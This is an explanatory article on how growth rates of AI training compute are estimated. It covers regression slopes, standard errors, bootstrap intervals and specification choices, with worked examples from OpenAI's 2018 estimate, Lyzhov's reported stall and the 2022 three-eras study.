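# Statistical choices and uncertainty in estimates of training compute growth

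## How a growth rate is estimated from a list of models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model, normally counting only the final training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers track training compute because it is one of the few inputs to AI progress that they can count, and because models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP for a small vision network of May 2010 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025.

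Estimates of how fast training compute grows vary widely. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) put the doubling time of training compute at 3.4 months. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found a doubling time of about 6 months for most models and about 10 months for the largest ones. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov counted less than one doubling of the largest training runs in three years, which Sevilla and colleagues summarise as a doubling time of more than two years. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 200,000 if it doubles every 3.4 months, about 1,000 if every 6 months, 64 if every 10 months and less than 6 if every two years. The lists of models behind these estimates overlap, and much of the disagreement comes from which models the analysts kept and what kind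 of line they fitted to the data.

### The data: one row per model

Estimating a growth rate requires only a date and an estimate of training compute for each model in a list. For Llama 2-70B, a language model from Meta, Epoch AI's database lists a date of 18 July 2023 and training compute of 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, quotes notes showing two ways of calculating the compute figure. Multiplying chip-hours by the speed of the chips and the share of that speed achieved gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while multiplying the number of parameters by the amount of training text and by six gives 8.4 × 10^23. Few models are so well documented, and of the 3,731 models in the database by late 2026, only 1,429 had a compute figure. Some dates are also approximate, because Epoch AI enters 1 July when only the year is known.

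Analysts rarely use every model in a list. Epoch AI's broadest trends use *notable* models, which meet at least one criterion such as a state-of-the-art result, many citations, historical importance or wide use. The citation threshold is more than 1,000 on the database's front page but more than 5,000 in *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's documentation of the criteria, which also lists training cost and staff discretion as grounds for inclusion. *Frontier* models are a narrower group, made up of those that ranked in the top N by training compute on the day of their release. Epoch AI used an N of 10 in its 2024 analysis, but its guide to the database fields now uses 5. A frontier model stays in the sample after later models surpass its training compute.

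### From a fitted line to a doubling time

If compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and the points lie around a straight line. The standard method, log-linear regression, fits that line:

log10(C) = a + b·t + error

Here C is a model's training compute, t its publication date in years, a the height of the line at the starting date and b its slope. The error is the vertical distance between the model and the line. Least squares, the usual fitting rule, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For the slope this gives

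b = Σ(t − mean t)(log10 C − mean log10 C) / Σ(t − mean t)²

Each model's influence on the slope is therefore proportional to its distance from the average date. Models at either end of the period can change the slope, while those in the middle mostly raise or lower the whole line.

The slope b is in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. Because log10(2) is about 0.301, compute doubles every 0.301/b years, or 3.61/b months.

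| Growth per year | Slope b (OOM per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | 0.36 | about 10 months |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

All three units are in use, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of headline figures, lets readers switch between them. Converting rounded figures can exaggerate small differences. Sevilla and colleagues report one slope of 0.7 OOM per year with a doubling time of 5.6 months, and another of 0.6 OOM per year with a doubling time of 5.7 months. The doubling times give almost the same growth, about 4.4x and 4.3x per year, but the rounded slopes give 5x and 4x.

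A more serious problem is that the doubling time is inversely proportional to b, which makes its uncertainty look much larger on the slow side. For notable models from February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gives growth of 4.4x per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The corresponding value of b is 0.64, with a range of 0.18 to 1.07, which is close to symmetric. The doubling time is 5.6 months, with a range of 3.4 to 20.5 months, so the slow end is about 15 months from the central estimate and the fast end only about 2.

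Once the range for b includes zero, the conversion to a doubling time fails, because a flat line never doubles and a falling one has a negative doubling time. For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues report a 95% interval for the doubling time of −4.1 to 35.5 months. The negative lower end comes from refits in which compute fell over time, not from very fast growth. Sorting by months puts those refits next to the fastest growth instead of beyond the slowest. It is safer to compute the interval for b and convert only at the end, if at all.

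### The standard error of the slope

Six invented models, released one year apart, are enough to show where an interval comes from.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | log10(C) | Distance from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 20.0 | −0.1 |
| B | 1 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 21.2 | +0.4 |
| C | 2 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 21.0 | −0.5 |
| D | 3 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 22.3 | +0.1 |
| E | 4 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 23.1 | +0.2 |
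| F | 5 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 23.5 | −0.1 |

The least-squares line is 20.1 + 0.7t, so compute grows 5.0x per year and doubles every 5.2 months. Nau (2014), in *Notes on linear regression analysis*, gives the standard error of such a slope, the typical size of the error in estimating it, as

SE(b) = s / (√n · sd(t))

The numerator, s, is the typical distance of a model from the line, here 0.35 OOM. It is the square root of the summed squared distances divided by n − 2, because the line's slope and intercept were estimated from the same data. The standard error is proportional to s. It shrinks with the square root of the number of models, n, so halving it takes four times as many models. The last term, sd(t), is the standard deviation of the dates, and the standard error is smaller when the models span a longer period. For the six models, the standard error is 0.35 / (2.45 × 1.71), or 0.083. A 90%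 interval extends 2.13 standard errors to each side of the estimated slope, from 0.52 to 0.88 OOM per year, or 3.3x to 7.5x per year. The 2.13 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the small sample.

Real data have a far larger n and far more scatter. GPT-4 and the image model SigLIP 400M came out twelve days apart in March 2023, and Epoch AI's compute estimates for them differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Even so, Epoch AI's regression on 428 notable models since 2010 yields growth of 4.7x per year, with a 90% interval of only 4.3x to 5.2x. The slope can look precise even when the line predicts individual models poorly. The formula for the standard error can be rewritten as b·√((1 − R²) / (R²·(n − 2))), where R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for. Here R² is 0.60, which gives a standard error of 0.027 OOM per year and an interval of about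 4.25x to 5.2x, in line with Epoch AI's.

The estimate looks precise, provided that the model behind the formula is right, a condition Nau insists on. The true trend must be straight, and the errors must be independent of one another, equally spread at all dates and roughly normal. Independence is doubtful here. Google's PaLM, U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva, all from 2022, have separate rows in the database, each with 2.5 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because the later three build on PaLM and their figures include its compute. Together the four rows carry little more information than one would, but the formula treats them as four independent observations.

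### The bootstrap, step by step

Many of the published intervals come from the bootstrap instead of the formula. Ideally, an analyst would collect many new samples of models and see how much the slope varies among them. Since there is only one sample, the bootstrap treats it as a stand-in for the larger population and repeatedly draws new samples from it.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the procedure for an average, and it works the same way for a slope. Draw six models at random from the six in the table, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Fit the line to this new set and write down its slope. Then repeat. Here are four draws out of a run of twenty:

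| Draw | Models drawn | Slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A, A, B, D, E, F | 0.71 | 5.1x |
| 2nd | B, C, C, C, E, E | 0.80 | 6.3x |
| 3rd | B, C, D, D, F, F | 0.65 | 4.4x |
| 8th | B, B, B, F, F, F | 0.58 | 3.8x |

The eighth draw has a low slope because it contained only two different models, one above the line early on and one below it at the end. Discarding the lowest and highest of the twenty slopes leaves a 90% percentile interval of 0.58 to 0.80, or 3.8x to 6.3x per year. The ends of the interval are imprecise with only twenty draws, and analysts use many more in practice. Sevilla and colleagues took 1,000, as did Epoch AI in 2024.

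The formula gave a wider range for the same six models, 3.3x to 7.5x. Some of the difference comes from using only twenty draws, but more draws would not eliminate it. Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals are too short in small samples. Least squares fits the line as closely as possible to the sampled points, so the scatter that the bootstrap reuses is smaller than the true scatter. The formula corrects for this with the n − 2 and the t distribution, but the bootstrap has no such correction. The problem is negligible with several hundred models but not with a dozen or so, as in some published trends for subgroups.

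### Sampling, measurement and specification

Both kinds of interval mainly measure *sampling error*, which arises because a different set of models from the same years would have given a slightly different slope.

The compute figures are themselves estimates, so they contain *measurement error*. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3. Epoch AI's methods documentation, *Estimation*, gives 90% bounds for each record: a factor of 3 either way for those rated "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative", which includes GPT-4. If such errors are random and unrelated to the date, they only add to the scatter, and s already includes them. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each figure by a random factor between ½ and 2 in every bootstrap draw. This is cautious because it adds new noise to figures that already contain some.

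Errors in the same direction at one end of the period are worse, because they change the slope and the interval does not reflect them. If model F actually used a third of the compute listed in the table, the slope would drop from 0.70 to 0.63, or from 5.0x to 4.3x per year. The same error for model D, near the middle of the period, would change the slope by only 0.01.

The third kind of uncertainty comes from the *specification*, the set of choices made before fitting: the data, the time window, the rule for outliers and the form of the trend. Standard errors and ordinary bootstraps are calculated with these choices held fixed. The six models show how much the estimated growth rate can depend on them.

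| Specification | Slope | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models, one line | 0.70 | 5.0x | 5.2 months |
| Window starts at B | 0.67 | 4.7x | 5.4 months |
| Window starts at C | 0.83 | 6.8x | 4.4 months |
| C left out | 0.68 | 4.8x | 5.3 months |
| Two lines with a jump between C and D, later line | 0.60 | 4.0x | 6.0 months |

Starting the window at C gives a slope outside the bootstrap interval for the full set, because an unusually small model is then at the start of the period, where it has the most leverage.

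### The choices an analyst has to make

The first choice is which models to count. A sample of notable models includes many small academic systems, so its trend describes the field at large, while the trend in a frontier sample describes the biggest training runs. Because a frontier sample is chosen by compute, it also leaves out most of the models far below the trend line, which reduces the scatter and therefore the standard error. In the invented data, keeping only models that set a compute record would drop C, which used less compute than B.

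The next choice is the window's start and end dates. A long window gives a steadier slope but averages over any change in growth rate within it. A short window gives a slope closer to current growth, but that slope depends heavily on a few models near the start and end dates.

An analyst may also remove compute outliers, which are models far from the trend of their time. Model C might be removed for this reason too. Removing it hardly changes the slope but cuts the standard error from 0.083 to 0.058, so the estimate looks about 30% more precise despite using one fewer data point. Removing an outlier near the end of a window would change the slope as well. No rule for removing outliers is neutral, because an extreme value may be an oddity or the first sign of a new trend.

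The estimated growth rate depends just as much on the shape of the trend. Instead of one straight line, an analyst can fit a kinked exponential, in which two growth rates meet at a breakpoint, or a discontinuous fit, which also allows a jump in level at that point. With a jump between C and D, the invented models grow at 0.5 OOM per year before it and 0.6 after it. Both rates are below the single line's 0.7 because the jump accounts for part of the rise. More flexible shapes always fit at least as well, so analysts need to penalize the extra parameters or test the fit on held-out data before preferring one.

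The last choice is how to calculate the interval, which includes whether to use the formula or the bootstrap, whether to add measurement noise, and what confidence level to use. Sevilla and colleagues report 95% intervals, while Epoch AI's later work mostly reports 90% intervals. For a roughly normal estimate, the 95% interval for b is about a fifth wider than the 90% interval from the same data.

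## OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time of 2018 and the stall that followed

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the 3.4-month doubling time in *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018. They put the growth in training compute since 2012 at more than 300,000-fold. The post includes a chart titled "AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero". AlexNet was a 2012 image classifier whose success drew many researchers to deep learning. AlphaGo Zero, which Google-owned DeepMind described in October 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

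OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) keeps the original wording, with 3.5 months in the opening sentence and 3.43 months in the chart caption. OpenAI later changed the opening to 3.4, the correct rounding. OpenAI's post also describes the growth as roughly a factor of 10 per year, although a doubling time of 3.43 months means growth of 11.3x per year.

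### Fifteen hand-picked results

The chart shows 15 models. OpenAI picked results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. These criteria leave much to judgment, and the choice of models greatly affects the level of the trend. Amodei and Hernandez left out of the fit six results from the same years that used little compute, which they list in an appendix. One is the model from the June 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 FLOP.) AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much four months later.

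Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in a model's design where they could and otherwise estimated compute from chip time, usually assuming 33% utilization. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Their estimate for Google's 2016 translation system is much rougher. They multiplied the published model's compute by 32 because the production system had used far more data. They thought a factor between 10 and 100 was plausible and took the geometric mean.

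OpenAI's post gives no confidence interval for the doubling time, but it contains enough data to approximate one. It has compute figures for 11 of the 15 models, and *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. The last column below shows each model's distance from a least-squares line through these twelve models. Where OpenAI made two estimates, the table uses the one based on counting operations.

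| Model | Date of paper | Petaflop/s-days | Distance from line (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | July 2012 | 0.0021 | +1.0 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0054 | +1.1 |
| Visualizing Conv Nets | November 2013 | 0.0062 | 0.0 |
| DQN | December 2013 | 0.000027 | −2.5 |
| Seq2Seq | September 2014 | 0.085 | +0.2 |
| VGG | September 2014 | 0.098 | +0.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 0.30 | −0.7 |
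| ResNet | December 2015 | 0.117 | −1.1 |
| Neural Machine Translation | September 2016 | 79 | +0.9 |
| Xception | October 2016 | 5.0 | −0.4 |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 22 | +0.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | +1.1 |

The line rises by 1.11 OOM per year, a doubling time of 3.2 months. This is close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, so the three missing models make little difference. The standard error of the slope is 0.20, so the 95% interval is 0.68 to 1.55 OOM per year, or a doubling time of 2.3 to 5.3 months. A dozen or so models are far too few to justify the decimal in "3.4 months".

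OpenAI described the trend as one in the largest training runs, but it fitted the line to some small ones too. DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games, used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet despite appearing over a year later. It does not seem to have met the criterion of using a lot of compute for its time. Because DQN came early in the period, its low compute makes the line steeper. Removing either DQN or AlphaGo Zero, the two most influential models in the sample, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Removing both gives 4.1 months, which is still fast growth.

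### What the endpoints alone give

A factor of 300,000 is 18.2 doublings, and the AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero papers came out 61 months apart. Dividing 61 by 18.2 gives a doubling time of 3.35 months. Including the other 13 models in the chart changes this estimate by less than a tenth of a month.

This agreement is partly luck. In the table, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero both lie 1.1 OOM above the fitted line, so a line joining them runs almost parallel to it. In general, the slope between two models is

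slope = trend + (e_end − e_start) / T

Here e is a model's distance above the trend in OOM, and T is the number of years between the two models. The two distances cancel only if they are equal. An unusual model affects the slope less in a regression, which uses the whole sample, than in an endpoint calculation, which uses only two models.

Errors in the compute estimates have little effect on the doubling time, because compute grew so much over this period. Suppose OpenAI's figures for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were each wrong by a factor of 3, in opposite directions. The growth would then be 33,000-fold or 2.7 million-fold instead of 300,000-fold, and the doubling time would be 4.1 or 2.9 months.

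The choice of starting model also matters little. In a list of models trained on large numbers of chips, Epoch AI gives 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP for SB-LM, a 2007 language model, which is about three times AlexNet's figure. If the trend starts in September 2012 at SB-LM's level of compute instead of AlexNet's, the doubling time is 3.6 months.

### The same window with 31 models

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend over nearly the same window, using about twice as many models. They included "large-scale" models in this fit and also fitted them separately. They defined a model as large-scale if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for its time.

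| Models | Window | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| Large-scale only | September 2015 to December 2017 | 7 | 3.0 months | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| All | December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| All | September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 |

(Their text puts the end of OpenAI's window in December 2018. The table's December 2017 fits the date of the first paper on AlphaZero, the last model in it.)

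The 3.7-month doubling time in the first row is close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, so the rapid growth was not peculiar to the 15 models that Amodei and Hernandez picked. The interval runs from about 4x to 20x per year, which includes the 5.7-month doubling time that the same researchers found for the whole period to 2022. Data from OpenAI's window alone therefore could not rule out the slower rate.

The narrow interval for the seven large-scale models is less reliable. The sample is small enough for the bootstrap to understate the uncertainty, the models span only 27 months, and selecting them by compute reduces their scatter.

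Compute doubled faster in each part of the period than in the whole because the fitted line for the second window starts well below the end of the first. The first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, a drop by a factor of 20. AlphaGo Zero and other very large runs of 2016 and 2017 pull up the end of the first line, and many smaller models early in the second window pull down the start of the second, which makes both lines steeper. A single line fitted to the whole period can't drop partway through, so its slope is lower.

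### The stall

OpenAI extended its chart back to 1959 when it updated its post in November 2019, but the latest model on the chart was still AlphaZero. Lyzhov's *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* added later models in the spring of 2021. The compute used for the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021.

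The largest run in Lyzhov's comparison was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model released in May 2020. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary, it took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That is 0.58 doublings in the 31 months between the two, or one doubling every 53 months. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have doubled about nine times over that period, growing by a factor of about 550.

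The 53-month doubling time is a much weaker estimate than the 3.35 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Each comes from only two models, but the growth behind the 53-month figure is smaller than the error in the data. If the ratio of 1.5 is off by up to a factor of 3, GPT-3 used anything from half the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which would be a decline, to 4.5 times as much, which would be a doubling every 14 months. Even 4.5 is far below the factor of 550 that the 3.4-month trend would have given, so the break with that trend does not depend on the exact ratio.

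One disputed estimate, of AlphaStar's training compute, could have changed that conclusion. AlphaStar was a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II. Lyzhov first estimated its training compute at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero's. A correction in the comments reduced this to 6 × 10^22 because single chips had been confused with boards that hold several. Another commenter pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24, which is 40 times the corrected figure and would have roughly continued the trend into 2019.

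The earlier estimate assumed that 600 versions of the system had each trained on 16 chips for 14 days. DeepMind's announcement was ambiguous, and Lyzhov read the 14 days as the length of the whole project, with new versions branching off from older ones along the way. As evidence, Lyzhov noted that the later versions were much stronger than the earlier ones, which suggests the earlier ones had stopped training. The compute estimate also drew on DeepMind's later paper on AlphaStar, which described the training in more detail.

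Lyzhov estimated that a model would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute to be on OpenAI's trend line in 2021. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's compute instead and doubling at OpenAI's rate from October 2017 to April 2021, about 12 doublings in 42 months, would put the largest run at about 3,500 times GPT-3's compute. Much of the difference arises because AlphaGo Zero was already above the trend line, by a factor of about 11 in the twelve-model fit.

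The stall also affected only the largest runs. Across the 62 models from December 2017 to February 2022 in Sevilla and colleagues' dataset, training compute doubled every 4.5 months. Most developers were using far less compute than AlphaGo Zero had, so they could increase it quickly without setting a record.

### How one outlier makes a boom and a stall

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that AlphaGo Master and its successor AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. The next model on a similar scale was Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020. The period OpenAI studied ended just after the 2017 jump, and Lyzhov's began there.

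The size of the effect is clearest when AlphaGo Zero is left out. Compute grew about 450,000-fold in the 92 months from AlexNet to GPT-3, or 0.74 OOM per year, a doubling time of 4.9 months. AlphaGo Zero lies 1.7 OOM (a factor of about 54) above a straight line between those two models.

This excess adds 0.34 OOM per year to the slope over the 5.1 years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, raising it from 0.74 to 1.08. It subtracts 0.67 OOM per year over the 2.6 years from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, leaving 0.07. The second distortion is larger because the period is about half as long. Steady growth with one extreme model in the middle would therefore produce both OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and Lyzhov's stall.

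The calculation does not prove that growth was steady, because it assumes a constant rate between AlexNet and GPT-3, and GPT-3 may itself have been above the trend. Epoch AI still found a slowdown around 2018 after removing both AlphaGo systems, though a milder one. The calculation does show that a record run is a poor place to start or end a period. Analysts are tempted to use one anyway, because a record often prompts the analysis.

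### The run that ended the stall

In October 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a language model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes its training on Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer with 4,480 A100 chips. In a test on 3,360 of the chips, each sustained 113 trillion operations per second, 36% of its theoretical maximum. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. At the speed measured in the test, the 3,360 chips would take about 26 days to perform that much computation.

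With this run included, doubling times calculated from just four models range from 3.4 to 53 months. The table combines OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise, the ratio of 1.5 between GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero, and Epoch AI's figures for the two language models.

| From | To | Months | Growth in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero | 61 | 300,000x | 3.4 months |
| AlexNet | GPT-3 | 92 | 450,000x | 4.9 months |
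| AlexNet | Megatron-Turing | 108 | 1.2 million x | 5.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 | 31 | 1.5x | 53 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | Megatron-Turing | 48 | 4.2x | 23 months |
| GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing | 16 | 2.8x | 11 months |

The three periods that begin with AlexNet give fairly similar doubling times, because the last model affects the estimate less when the period is long and the total rise is large. When the period begins with AlphaGo Zero, adding one more model cuts the doubling time by more than half. Growth after GPT-3 was still much slower than OpenAI's rate, which would have multiplied compute by 28 in the 16 months between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing.

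### Fitting a line to the records

Using every record instead of two endpoints may not solve the problem. In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues fitted trends to record-setting models, which used more compute than any earlier model.

| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2016 | Records | 7 | 7.2 months | 3.1 to 11.9 | 0.81 |
| 2016 to 2022 | Records, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 7 | 8.5 months | 2.3 to 19.3 | 0.66 |
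| 2016 to 2022 | Records, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 9 | 7.5 months | 6.1 to 7.1 (as printed) | 0.93 |

For the second row, which includes the AlphaGo systems, Sevilla and colleagues give a doubling time of one year in the appendix's text but 8.5 months in its table. The 8.5-month figure is probably correct, because the table's slope of 0.4 OOM per year and its rise from 4 × 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP over about six years both correspond to a doubling time of about nine months. The interval in the last row also contains an error, because its upper end is below the median of 7.6 months. The slopes printed beside it, 0.3 to 0.6 OOM per year, correspond to doubling times of 6 to 12 months.

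Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero increases the number of records from seven to nine. These two models used so much compute that several later models did not exceed them, and those later models become records when the two are removed. One extreme run can thus affect a fit to records both through its own position and by keeping other models out of the sample. This also explains why the fit improves so much in the last row, where R² rises from 0.66 to 0.93.

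Without the AlphaGo systems, the records after 2016 grew at almost the same rate as those before, and both rates are less than half of OpenAI's. But training compute jumped between the two periods. The fitted line for 2009 to 2016 ends at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the next one starts at about 10^21, even without AlphaGo Master and Zero. OpenAI fitted one straight line across this jump, which made the line steeper. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the jump to a separate group of very large models that began to appear in late 2015.

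They caution against regressing on records, because outliers are likely to dominate such trends. In their view, records reflect expensive efforts to beat the state of the art more than the underlying growth in compute. Records are also few, and because they can never fall, the points are not independent. Errors in the compute estimates do not cancel out, because an overestimate can turn an ordinary model into a record and an underestimate can remove a true record from the sample.

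One argument for using records is that the most compute-intensive models arguably deserve the most attention because they are the most likely to advance the frontier, as Sevilla and colleagues concede in a footnote. OpenAI had made a similar argument for tracking the compute used to train single models, which it thought was the measure most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

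Garfinkel argues in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that whether this argument succeeds depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's data are clearly relevant if progress depends mostly on what the team with the fewest limits on computing power can do. But the data cover only the best-resourced projects, so they are of little use for predicting the future if progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

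Epoch AI's top-10 rule for frontier models is a compromise that keeps AlphaGo Zero in the sample but lets later models enter without exceeding its training compute.

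## Splitting models into two groups: the 2022 study of three eras

A few very large runs can skew a single fitted line, as the AlphaGo systems did. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues tried to avoid this by putting models with exceptionally high compute in a separate group and fitting each group separately. They estimated that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with the long-run improvement in computer chips, and about every 6 months afterwards. They also identified a separate trend of "large-scale" models, which began in late 2015 at a much higher level of compute and had a doubling time of about 10 months. These are the three eras of the study's title, although the third runs alongside the second.

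### Sorting models by Z-score

The dataset had 123 "milestone" models published between 1952 and 2022. To be included, a model needed a learning component, experimental results and an advance on the state of the art, plus a sign of notability such as more than 1,000 citations. The researchers relied on their own judgment for papers from 2020 onward, which had not had time to collect citations.

They then compared each model with others from about the same time, using a Z-score:

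Z = (log10 C − mean of neighbours) / standard deviation of neighbours

Z uses the mean and standard deviation of the neighbours' log compute. Sevilla and colleagues dropped models with a Z below −2 as low-compute outliers. They labelled models with a Z of 0.76 or more "large-scale" and the rest "regular-scale".

OpenAI's figures are enough to calculate the score for one model, Google's Neural Architecture Search of November 2016, by hand. Six other models with known compute came out within a year and a half of it.

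| Neighbour | Date | Petaflop/s-days | log10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 0.30 | −0.52 |
| ResNet | December 2015 | 0.117 | −0.93 |
| Neural Machine Translation | September 2016 | 79 | 1.90 |
| Xception | October 2016 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 0.089 | −1.05 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | 3.27 |

The six logarithms have a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 1.74. Neural Architecture Search used 22 petaflop/s-days, which has a logarithm of 1.34, so its Z-score is (1.34 − 0.56) / 1.74, or 0.45. That makes it regular-scale. Without AlphaGo Zero, the mean falls to 0.02 and the standard deviation to 1.26, which raises the score to 1.05, well into the large-scale range. An extreme neighbour raises both the mean and the spread, so it can cause other large models to be classed as regular-scale. Each model has more neighbours in the full dataset,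 so any one of them matters less.

The study defines a model's neighbours inconsistently, as models published within 1.5 years of it in the methods text but within 2 years in the caption of the adjacent table. In the small sample above, this makes no difference for Neural Architecture Search. For AlphaGo Zero, the wider window adds Deep Speech 2 and ResNet and raises the score from 2.0 to 2.4. Widening the window affects the newest models most, since they have only older and generally smaller neighbours.

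Two other features of the rule affect the fits. The researchers removed only low-compute outliers, because they were interested in the models that pushed compute up. In the text they count five such outliers, from fairly new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek, but in a figure caption they count seven. They also applied the 0.76 threshold only from about 2016, so a 2012 model counted as regular-scale no matter how much more compute it used than its contemporaries. The definition therefore partly determines when the large-scale trend begins.

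### The growth rates

| Models | Period | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2010 to 2022 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 | 4.4x |
| Regular-scale | 2016 to 2022 | 5.9 months | 4.6 to 8.5 (from a refit giving 6.0) | 4.1x |
| Large-scale, one sample | 2016 to 2022 | 9.9 months | about 8 to 18 | 2.3x |
| Large-scale, another sample | 2016 to 2022 | 10.7 months | 7.9 to 25.6 | 2.2x |

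The two large-scale rows come from slightly different sets of models. (The interval in the first row is converted from Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.6x to 3.0x per year for it.) The upper ends of the intervals, 18 and 26 months, correspond to slopes only 0.06 OOM per year apart (0.20 and 0.14). With only about 20 models, adding or removing one or two is enough to produce such a difference.

The choice of starting date hardly changed the estimate. Sevilla and colleagues started in 2010 because researchers were by then training large networks on graphics chips and getting competitive results, though many histories of deep learning begin with AlexNet in September 2012. Starting with AlexNet removes only five of the 98 models and gives a doubling time of 5.7 months instead of 5.6. Those five have a lot of leverage because they are the earliest, but they evidently lie close to the line fitted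 to the others.

Subject area mattered more.

| Domain | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | −4.1 to 35.5 |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 |

Games have the shortest doubling time, but it is by far the least certain. The 13 models range from modest research projects to AlphaGo Zero, and different games may need very different amounts of compute. The lower end of the interval is negative because compute fell over time in some bootstrap samples, and it corresponds to compute halving every 4.1 months.

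The interval for the slope runs from 0.0 to 1.1 OOM per year, or from no growth to about 13x per year, so the games data alone cannot establish that compute grew at all.

### Which errors the bootstrap covers

Sevilla and colleagues based the random factor between ½ and 2 in their bootstrap on a comparison of two methods of estimating compute. The methods' estimates differed by about a factor of 2 on a few papers where both could be used.

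The added noise widens the intervals very little. The factors are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 OOM. The models published after December 2017 scatter around their common line by about 1.3 OOM, assuming their dates are spread evenly. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so the noise raises the total scatter to 1.31 OOM and widens the interval by about 1%. For large-scale models, whose scatter is closer to 0.5 OOM, the interval widens by about 6%.

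Drawing a separate factor for each model treats the errors as independent, so an overestimate for one model tends to cancel an underestimate for another. But some errors are shared across models. Where a paper gave only the training time, the researchers often guessed the type of chip from the year of publication, and often assumed that the chips ran at 10% of their maximum speed. OpenAI had usually assumed 33%, which gives 3.3 times as much compute for the same training time. This difference shifts the estimates for all the affected models in the same direction.

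A shared error changes the slope if it affects only one part of the period. Suppose all the figures before 2016 are too low by a factor of 3, or 0.48 OOM, and the later ones are correct. For models spread evenly over 12 years, a step of that size in the middle adds 1.5 × 0.48 / 12, or 0.06 OOM per year, to the slope. The true doubling time would then be 6.2 months instead of the estimated 5.6. The bootstrap does not cover this kind of error, which could be as large as the distance from the estimate to the end of the 95% interval.

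The researchers had received few corrections since publishing the dataset, and they expected undetected mistakes to be a significant source of error.

### One population cut in two

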